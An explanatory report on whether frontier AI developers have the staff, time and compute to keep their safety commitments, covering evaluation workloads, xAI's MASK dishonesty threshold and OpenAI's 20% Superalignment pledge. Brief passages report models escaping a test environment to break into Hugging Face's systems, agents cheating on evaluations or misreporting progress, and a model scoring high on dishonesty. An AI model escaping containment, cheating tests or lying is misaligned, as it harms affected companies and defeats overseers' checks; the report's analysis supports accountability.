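# When AI developers promise more safety work than they have the staff and time to do

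## What have AI developers promised, and what does each promise require?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023 these companies have publicly said they will do specific safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Such a statement is a commitment, whether it is voluntary or required by law.

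Keeping a commitment takes staff hours, calendar time and computing power. A company's capacity is how much of these it can devote to its commitments, and its load is how much it would need to keep them in a given period. The reserve is the capacity left over after the expected load, provided that no other project can take it. The reserve margin is capacity minus load, divided by load, so a team with 1,200 tester-hours in a quarter and 1,000 hours of testing to do has a margin of 20%. A company has overcommitted when load exceeds capacity, which can happen at peak times even if average load is below capacity. If two releases fall in the same fortnight, the team with the 20% margin may be overcommitted for those two weeks.

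### Where the commitments come from

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. They also promised to publish a report on each significant release. Developers usually publish this report as a system card, or model card, which describes a model's tests and risks.

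Both promises applied only to models "within scope". In July, that meant only models more powerful than any then on the market, so neither promise would apply if a company released a model slightly behind the best. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. The amount of work required therefore depends on how often a company surpasses its own best model.

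Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has the full text. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers the developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to all this. That phrase is the closest either the White House text or the Seoul text comes to a promise of capacity, and it includes no number.

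Some frameworks are older than the Seoul summit. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in September 2023, and after several rewrites the policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. By December 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Legislators have since built on these company frameworks. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a commitment that a company once made voluntarily can become a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

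### What the work consumes

Red-teaming takes specialists' time. The White House text names weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication and societal harms such as bias as areas that need attention, and these call for different experts. A virologist cannot fill in for a hacker. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming a subset of the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. METR was working as an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or practices with access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The developer's staff also have to give time to such a visit, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this may slow or displace their other work.

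Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, requires calendar time with a model that has nearly stopped changing. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a test on an early checkpoint can miss whatever later training adds. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for instance, the tests for misuse and dishonesty used the final release checkpoint, while the tests of hacking and weapons-related knowledge used one from shortly before release. Money cannot easily buy more testing time, since doubling the number of testers does not halve the time needed. If they find a fault, the developer has to fix it and somebody has to test again.

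Evaluation also takes computing power, which the developer could otherwise use to serve customers or train the next model. xAI's hacking test, for example, consists of forty challenges in which the model uses tools and runs code. Automated tests like this one shift some of the work from people to machines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company needed evaluations that could keep up with its more frequent model releases. OpenAI also wanted "periodic deeper dives", which still require experts and time, to check that the automated tests remained valid.

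Incident response covers noticing, stopping, investigating and reporting a harmful event, and it can't be scheduled in advance. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) lists real-time monitoring with alerts, escalation by employees and feedback from users as ways to learn of an incident. An investigation follows and, where the law requires one, a report to the authorities within a deadline. OpenAI has described monitors for its Astra model that trigger a security response to review and interrupt risky activity. Such an alert is of little use at night unless someone is available to act on it. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

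Investigating an incident can take even more work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the models had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the incident was so large that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

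### How the wording hides the amount

Charnock and colleagues compare the current wording of developers' promises on outside testing. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate its models "when available and feasible". Anthropic will document evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind includes "external evaluations" in its risk assessments, also "as appropriate". Its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* uses a variant, "where required or appropriate".

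The phrases release the companies from the work on different grounds. OpenAI's depends partly on supply. If no qualified evaluator is free before the launch, OpenAI has kept its word without any outside test. "Feasible" gives a company more room, since it can make a long test infeasible by choosing a tight release date. "As appropriate" depends on the developer's own opinion of what a model needs. Read literally, Anthropic's sentence is also a promise about what its risk reports will contain, and only indirectly a promise to hire anyone. Unless the law requires outside testing, all three companies could do none and still keep their word. In practice, both Anthropic and OpenAI have done more, letting outside evaluators test checkpoints before release.

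Developers have a reasonable case for not committing to specific tests in advance. The White House text describes the evaluation of models as an open area of scientific inquiry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A company that fixed its test list in 2023 would have spent the following years running obsolete tests. This uncertainty is a much weaker reason for not saying how much testing they will do, because a company that does not know which tests it will run next year can still announce how many tester-days it has set aside, or publish afterwards how many it used.

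Anthropic's policy does include numbers for other commitments. The company will publish a risk report every three to six months, ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, and share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. The policy's only provision on resources is that a named officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". The EU's code appears to push companies to address resources, since a template that METR (2025) based on it has headings for adequate evaluation resources and for the allocation of appropriate resources. Companies would still decide the amounts under those headings.

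Vague wording also makes the promises hard to check, as Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). To score the companies, they had to turn the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The sixteen companies averaged 53% on public evidence up to the end of 2024. A zero on an indicator meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public documentation, so a company may have done the work without disclosing it. If a company had not done the work, the score doesn't show why.

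### Shortage, allocation and interpretation

A company may fail to do the safety work it promised for different reasons, which call for very different remedies. It may have a shortage of staff, time or computing power. It may have enough of these but allocate them to other work. Or it may interpret the promise narrowly and conclude that it has done all the promise required.

If a company has too few staff to keep its safety promises, it can solve the problem by hiring more people or promising less. If it has enough staff but assigns them to other work, hiring won't help as long as the company can move the new staff to the next product launch. It would help to set aside resources that other projects cannot use, or to give someone the authority to delay a release. If the company interprets its promises narrowly, they need tighter wording, and someone outside the company needs to decide what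 they mean.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has a shortage of safety staff or has chosen to allocate its resources elsewhere, and the answer can depend on the period considered. A week before a release, a safety team of five with enough work for eight has a shortage, because nobody can hire and train three specialists in a week. Over two years, the size of that team is an allocation decision, which is hard to dispute at a company that pays for billion-dollar training runs. Assessing a claim of shortage therefore requires knowing when the shortage began and whether the company could have acted sooner. The hedges in developers' promises make these questions harder to pursue, because "when available and feasible" excuses a shortage in advance and "as appropriate" does the same for an allocation decision.

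Disputes over how to interpret a promise are easier to document, because the promise and the company's reading of it are often both published. These disputes can still be hard to separate from a lack of means. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with a "High" rating for cyber capability. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group The Midas Project, argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long stretches. By Gallagher's account, OpenAI also conceded that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, the condition on which its narrow reading depended.

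### xAI's honesty threshold

A case at xAI is easier to judge because xAI had written down a number. Few companies do this. METR singles out xAI and the start-up Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and planned an updated version within three months. It took six. In the resulting *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, xAI (2025) made it a criterion for deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below "1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of test questions that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

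xAI's model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, is dated August 26. It reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%, far above the limit xAI had set six days earlier. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". But in the same card, xAI writes that the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model, and that it therefore ran most of the tests it had run on its main model, Grok 4.

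According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The card is less explicit and does not mention the threshold. xAI's framework did allow an exception when the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark for a particular "type of release", such as releasing a model with hacking skills only to trusted defenders. To use that exception, xAI would have had to weigh the benefits of this release against its risks, and it did not do so for dishonesty in the card.

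Whether the breach was dangerous is a separate question. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the MASK benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, the limit xAI broke offered little protection, although xAI had chosen it.

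These documents show no sign of a shortage of testing. xAI tested the final release checkpoint and published the result, so more testers would not have changed the outcome. Bringing the rate below 50% might have required further training and a later launch. xAI may have chosen to launch sooner instead, but the published documents don't mention such a choice. The published rule has no exception for coding models, although the release makes sense only if one existed.

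xAI kept the number for a while. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just inside the limit (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, which must be a slip for dishonesty). In the framework that it wrote for California's law in December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the threshold word for word, with no exemption for coding models beside it. The version of June 2026 has no MASK threshold and no other numerical limit. In that version xAI undertakes to release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and it is xAI that does the determining. MASK results still appear in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August of that year.

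## How can a promise outgrow the people and time behind it?

Most safety commitments have to be met again for each new model. A company that promises to test every frontier model before release has more testing to do when it releases models more often, but the size of its testing team depends on hiring decisions that may be a year old. The company can become overcommitted even if the promise stays the same and no testers leave.

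### Load, capacity and reserve margin

A testing team's load over a year is the number of models multiplied by the hours each one needs, plus the hours that incidents take. Its capacity is the number of people multiplied by each person's productive hours, which are fewer than their paid hours because people also attend meetings, train colleagues and repair their tools. The reserve margin is capacity minus load, divided by load.

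In an invented example, a company has twelve evaluators who each do 30 productive hours of testing a week, 46 weeks a year. Together they do 360 hours a week, or 16,560 a year. Each release needs 1,800 hours, which is five weeks' work for the whole team.

| Invented schedule | Hours available | Hours needed | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight releases in a year | 16,560 | 14,400 | 15% |
| Nine releases in a year | 16,560 | 16,200 | 2% |
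| Ten releases in a year | 16,560 | 18,000 | −8% |
| Two releases in the same five weeks | 1,800 | 3,600 | −50% |

The table leaves out incidents. With eight releases, 2,160 hours remain for them, and an incident that occupied half the team for twelve weeks would use all of those hours. An increase in testing time from 1,800 to 2,070 hours per release would also use them all. The team could not test ten releases even in a year without incidents. The company would need fifteen evaluators to test ten and restore its 15% margin.

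The last row can occur in a year with only eight releases and a positive margin overall. Spare hours in March don't help in October, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The company could cover the peak by doubling the team to 24, but those people would have testing work for less than half the year. Moving one launch by five weeks would be much cheaper.

A team with a positive margin can also be short of one skill. Suppose two of the twelve evaluators are biologists and each release needs 400 hours of their time. They have 2,760 hours between them, but eight releases need 3,200. The company has overcommitted its biologists, although the team as a whole still has a 15% margin.

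### Why delay rises steeply near full use

Work that arrives while a team is busy has to wait, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is:

average time = the job's own length ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

When a team is busy 50% of the time, a job takes on average twice as long to finish as the work itself requires. At 80% it takes five times as long, and at 90% ten times. The team can only work off a backlog in its spare time. Going from 80% to 90% halves that spare time, so the average time to finish a job doubles, even though the team is doing only an eighth more work.

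With eight releases, the invented team uses 87% of its capacity, and the formula gives an average of 38 weeks to complete a five-week test. The formula makes harsh assumptions: jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary widely, and the team takes them one at a time from a single queue. A developer could avoid such a long delay by planning its releases. If it spaced the eight evenly, a new model would arrive every five and three-quarter weeks, the team would finish each test in five, and no model would wait. Most real schedules fall somewhere between random and evenly spaced, since training runs overrun and competitors' launches prompt early releases. In general, the more irregular the arrivals and the job lengths, the more spare capacity a team needs to keep delays short.

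Incidents fit the random model better than releases do, and one incident may take an afternoon while the next takes two months. A team that responds to incidents therefore needs more slack than a team that tests models on a schedule, but a manager who sees the slack as waste will be tempted to fill it with other work.

In the queue model, overload only causes delay. When the launch date is fixed, the team has to run fewer tests, repeat them less or make them shorter. People outside the company would notice a late launch, but they are much less likely to notice reduced testing, which tends to make the model look safer.

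### What pushes the load up

The best evidence for that bias comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Its paper *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task models can complete with 80% reliability on different budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The paper measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have understated the models' skill by a factor of seven.

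AISI had seen the same effect in earlier work with the security firm Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The researchers warn that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could push it past a safety framework's threshold.

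The number of tokens a test needs also grows with the difficulty of the task. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. But extra tokens made little difference on a benchmark of health questions, and AISI has tested the link with human working time only in software engineering and hacking, though hacking is one of the dangers that developers have promised to test for.

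The problem may get worse. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) points out that some models now keep improving when they spend more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. Tillman, who works at the research group Forethought, thinks this makes tests of dangerous capabilities much harder. Testers can no longer treat the training budget as a natural place to stop.

Tests also become less useful as models get stronger. METR estimates a model's abilities from the length of the tasks it can complete, which requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks, its *Progress Report* for December 2025 to February 2026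 described even the expanded collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A developer with a safety threshold at 40 hours could not have told from this result whether the model had crossed it.

METR needed longer tasks and had them by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from the new collection. The paper's full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An evaluator who promises to keep testing models for the same danger has to keep building new tests for it, on top of the hours spent on each release.

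### What evaluations cost

A single test run is often cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total cost rises with the number of tasks and repeats. The conference paper *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Those 535 runs would cost a little over $5,000 at AISI's average price.

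Broader tests cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures from many benchmarks. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Doing this eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are erratic. On one customer-service benchmark, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. The leaderboard's team has stopped adding models for now to work on reliability.

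These sums can be prohibitive for a university, but they are small for a developer, given that Hugging Face puts the price of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. A developer that skips the repeats to save money is choosing to spend it on something else.

Building new tests costs far more than running old ones, mainly because it takes experts' time. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of METR wanting 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do every task to see how long it takes would require 3,200 hours of work. The post puts the cost at more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. The invented team of twelve would need nine weeks for this, if its members had the right skills, and would have no time for releases during those weeks.

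Some tests also need rare materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder hacking benchmark that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

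### What holds capacity down

A company can buy computing power within days, but hiring experienced evaluators takes much longer. It has to find people with the right expertise, persuade them to turn down other offers and teach them its systems. Evaluators who are already overloaded usually do the teaching, so hiring can reduce capacity for a while before it adds any. If a company starts recruiting only after a queue has formed, the new evaluators will be ready too late to help with the next few releases.

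Some testing steps cannot run in parallel. OpenAI's MLE-Bench benchmark gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 data-science competitions. A tester with 75 machines can finish in a day, and adding more machines would not shorten that. If a software fault spoils the results, the tester needs another day. Long hacking tasks have the same problem, because an agent may need to explore, fail and correct itself within one continuous attempt. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* distinguishes between the gains from this serial work and the gains from many separate attempts, and concludes that evaluators will have to keep lengthening the serial runs.

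Outside testers have less control than the developer over how much testing they can do. According to Axios, they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, and some have had only days to test before a launch. More staff would not help a tester who has already reached the limit.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators with three weeks or less can try existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. The developer's staff who know how to set up secure access for outsiders may also lack the time. Longer access also means starting on an earlier checkpoint, which may differ too much from the released model.

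*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. These shares are assumptions, and a real company's may differ. With this split, the developer could double the safety share by taking a tenth of the computing power it uses to develop stronger models. So when a developer lacks computing power for safety, it has usually given that power to another team.

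Safeguards can also take a large share of computing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Unlike a test before release, monitoring has to continue for as long as the models run, so its load grows with their use.

### How much capacity can automation add?

The most promising solution is to have AI do the testing. Models already run tests, score answers and read records of what other models did. If they let each evaluator do twice as much work, the invented company could manage its ten releases without hiring anyone.

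Automation can cut much of the repetitive work. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool for testers who face longer evaluations, some needing hundreds of millions of tokens, and shorter gaps between releases. Testers commonly run every question the same number of times. The tool stops repeating a question once the estimate is precise enough and concentrates on questions where the result is still uncertain. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tried it on an example with 200 questions and ten repeats of each. Across nine settings, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned 2,000 trials without changing the overall conclusions. The tool is designed to be more cautious about stopping when a model almost always fails, because a rare success at something dangerous may be what the tester needs to find.

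Shortcuts for testing models have worked less well on long tasks than on simple questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in how models rank. For agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* offers some hope that small runs can replace large ones, since 20 runs of at most a million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. But those runs poorly predicted which new tasks a new model could do. This matters less for ranking models than for testing dangerous capabilities, because those tests exist largely to find such tasks.

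Somebody also has to check whether a result means what it appears to mean. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models can have the same success rate even if one takes more disruptive actions or misreports its progress. Software bugs can also distort the rate. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 describes runs on long tasks that looked successful until METR found the agent had cheated.

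AI can help with this checking too. METR's progress report for June to August 2025 describes experiments in which models received clues to the answers. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. A person still has to decide what to do about flagged cases and check from time to time what the monitor misses. Independent checks are even more necessary when a developer uses a model to help evaluate that same model, as Anthropic does with Claude.

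Designing new tests is the work that saturated benchmarks make most necessary, but so far it has proved the hardest to automate. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This was one exercise and models are improving quickly, so the result may not last.

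Suppose the invented team spends 1,200 of its 1,800 hours per release on running and scoring tests, and 600 on designing them, interpreting the results and deciding what to do. If automation removes 90% of the running and scoring work, each release takes 720 hours, and the team can handle 23 releases a year instead of nine. A perfect tool that also removed the remaining 120 hours of running and scoring would raise the number only to 27, because the 600 hours of judgement would remain. If harder models doubled the need for judgement to 1,200 hours, the team with the 90% tool could handle only twelve releases.

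The company's other teams will also use AI. Newsroom America mentions a METR study, published the same month, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If faster research means twice as many releases, a testing team that has halved its hours per release still has the same total workload. Automation adds to the reserve only if it speeds up testing more than it speeds up the work that needs testing.

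## What happened to OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and they gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised the project 20% of its computing power, a more specific commitment than the "sufficient resources" for safety that companies promised at the Seoul summit ten months later.

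OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" ("compute" means computing power). Later, it said it would dedicate the 20% "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

The team's plan depended more on computing power than on people. The team had about 20 members and wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the team knew from the pledge that "there will be compute to do this". He said 20% was large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but that with a much larger share, people might have doubted that OpenAI could keep the promise and still train frontier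 models.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

The team lasted less than a year. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI allocated its computing power through a budget that it reassessed every quarter, and the Superalignment team got its share from that budget like other teams. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra processors, known as "flex" compute. The sources told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on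 using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Neither account is consistent with a protected budget, since the first implies that the team's computing power depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, and the second that OpenAI never set the 20% aside.

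In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Older chips do fewer calculations per hour, so if the figure is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller.

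### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman about the pledge in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety", what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not. The senators' wording was looser than OpenAI's, since it left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

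Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the computing resources "we had secured", to be provided over several years. He wrote that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" rather than to a single team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI answered yes, so it did not have to give one.

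Kwon's words "had secured" limited the pledge to computing power from 2023, but public accounts soon left out that limit. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described a promise of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources". Altman's post the next day, which appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), didn't mention the limit either. Someone who read only the post would reasonably conclude that OpenAI was committing a fifth of all its computing power to safety.

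Some evidence from 2023 supports OpenAI's claim that the pledge was never for one team. In the original announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. That summer, Leike said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the computing power was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the Superalignment team might develop a method, and another team might then use most of the processors to scale it up.

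The claim that the pledge covered AI safety in general is much weaker. In 2023 OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Leike told AXRP that probably more than a hundred people in other teams were working on aligning OpenAI's current models. If the computing power those teams used counts toward the pledge, OpenAI could have met some or all of it with work it was going to do anyway.

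### 20% of what, and when?

Leike said on both podcasts that "secured to date" meant all the computing power OpenAI could already use or had ordered. The pledge was therefore 20% of a fixed amount, which OpenAI did not publish. When AXRP's host asked whether OpenAI would commit the same share of any computing power it acquired later, Leike said that would depend on how things went.

OpenAI also did not set a schedule for providing the computing power. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the total in the fourth.

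These details matter a lot when a company is growing fast. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* lists the company's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. It roughly tripled each year. The table shows what the pledge could mean at an invented company that starts with 100 units of computing power and triples it every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700.

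| Reading of "20%" | Units for safety in years 1 to 4 | Total | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the company has each year | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the original amount, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the original amount, every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the original amount, mostly in year 4 | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

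The most demanding interpretation of the pledge requires forty times as much computing power as the least demanding. Suppose the company gives safety work 5 units of computing power every year. If the pledge meant 5% of the original amount each year, the company has kept it. If it meant 20% of the original amount each year, the company has delivered a quarter of what it promised. If it meant 20% of all the company's computing power over the four years, the company has delivered a fortieth. By the fourth year, the 5 units are less than 0.2% of the company's computing power.

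The same problem affects the New Yorker's figure. If the team got 2% of OpenAI's 2024 capacity, that was 0.012 gigawatts, or 6% of OpenAI's 2023 capacity. That would be far short of 20% a year but slightly more than 5%. If the team got 1% of the 2023 capacity, OpenAI would have missed the 5% target too, but would still have been on schedule if most of the computing power was due in the fourth year. Including the chips on order in July 2023 would raise every target by an unknown amount.

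On the least demanding readings, keeping the promise also takes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power every year. Measured by electricity, OpenAI's 2025 capacity could do a fifth of a year's work at 2023 capacity in about eight days. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so the real figure is probably lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. By that measure, the work would take between four and five days. Even if OpenAI had already ordered all of its 2024 capacity by July 2023, the electricity-based figure would rise to only about 23 days.

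The four years end in July 2027, so on a literal reading OpenAI still has time to keep the promise. But it also aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by then, and researchers who receive most of their processors in the final year have little time to learn from the results. In the baseline economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a developer that takes computing power from customers for safety research does best to concentrate that research early, because what researchers learn reduces the danger from later models.

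If all safety work counts, OpenAI may already have kept the promise. The safety monitoring that Constantin reported in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing used by the systems it covers, which makes it about 17% of their new total. The pledge was for a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity, which is only about 2% of its 2025 capacity, so monitoring even a modest part of its systems could use that much. Monitoring may be valuable, but it is different from the long-term research that OpenAI announced in 2023.

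### An allocation decision

The team lacked computing power mainly because of how OpenAI allocated it. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled between 2023 and 2024, while its leaders were refusing the team's requests. Processors may well have been scarce in any one quarter, because ChatGPT and the next model needed them too. But OpenAI had chosen the 20% figure itself and could have set the processors aside from the start. The pledge's vague wording mattered mostly afterwards, when it made the outcome easier to defend.

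Low use of computing power in the first year could be reasonable, since a team of 20 to 25 people with untested methods may have had no good use for a fifth of OpenAI's total. Leike said in 2023 that the team might need much less than the full amount and still had to work out how to use it wisely. He was also confident that the team could get more than 20% if it had a good plan. This would explain why processors sat unclaimed, but Kahn's sources said the team asked for more computing power and didn't get it.

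OpenAI could have reserved the 20% for the team by lending unclaimed processors to other projects on the condition that the team could take them back. Instead, the team had a public promise and a place in the quarterly budget, where it competed with projects that earned money or produced the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives some reason to think that OpenAI could have made a firmer commitment without giving up much. Among the fixed shares that the paper tests, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work sacrifices little, unless the research also makes models more capable.

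### What the missing figures leave open

OpenAI has not published how much of the pledged computing power it has used. Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's figure concern the Superalignment team, so they don't show how much computing power other teams used on the same problem, or how much OpenAI has used on it since the team closed. The evidence about the team is stronger. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike complained publicly under his own name. In his answer on the pledge, Kwon disputed what it covered but did not challenge the reports of what the team received.

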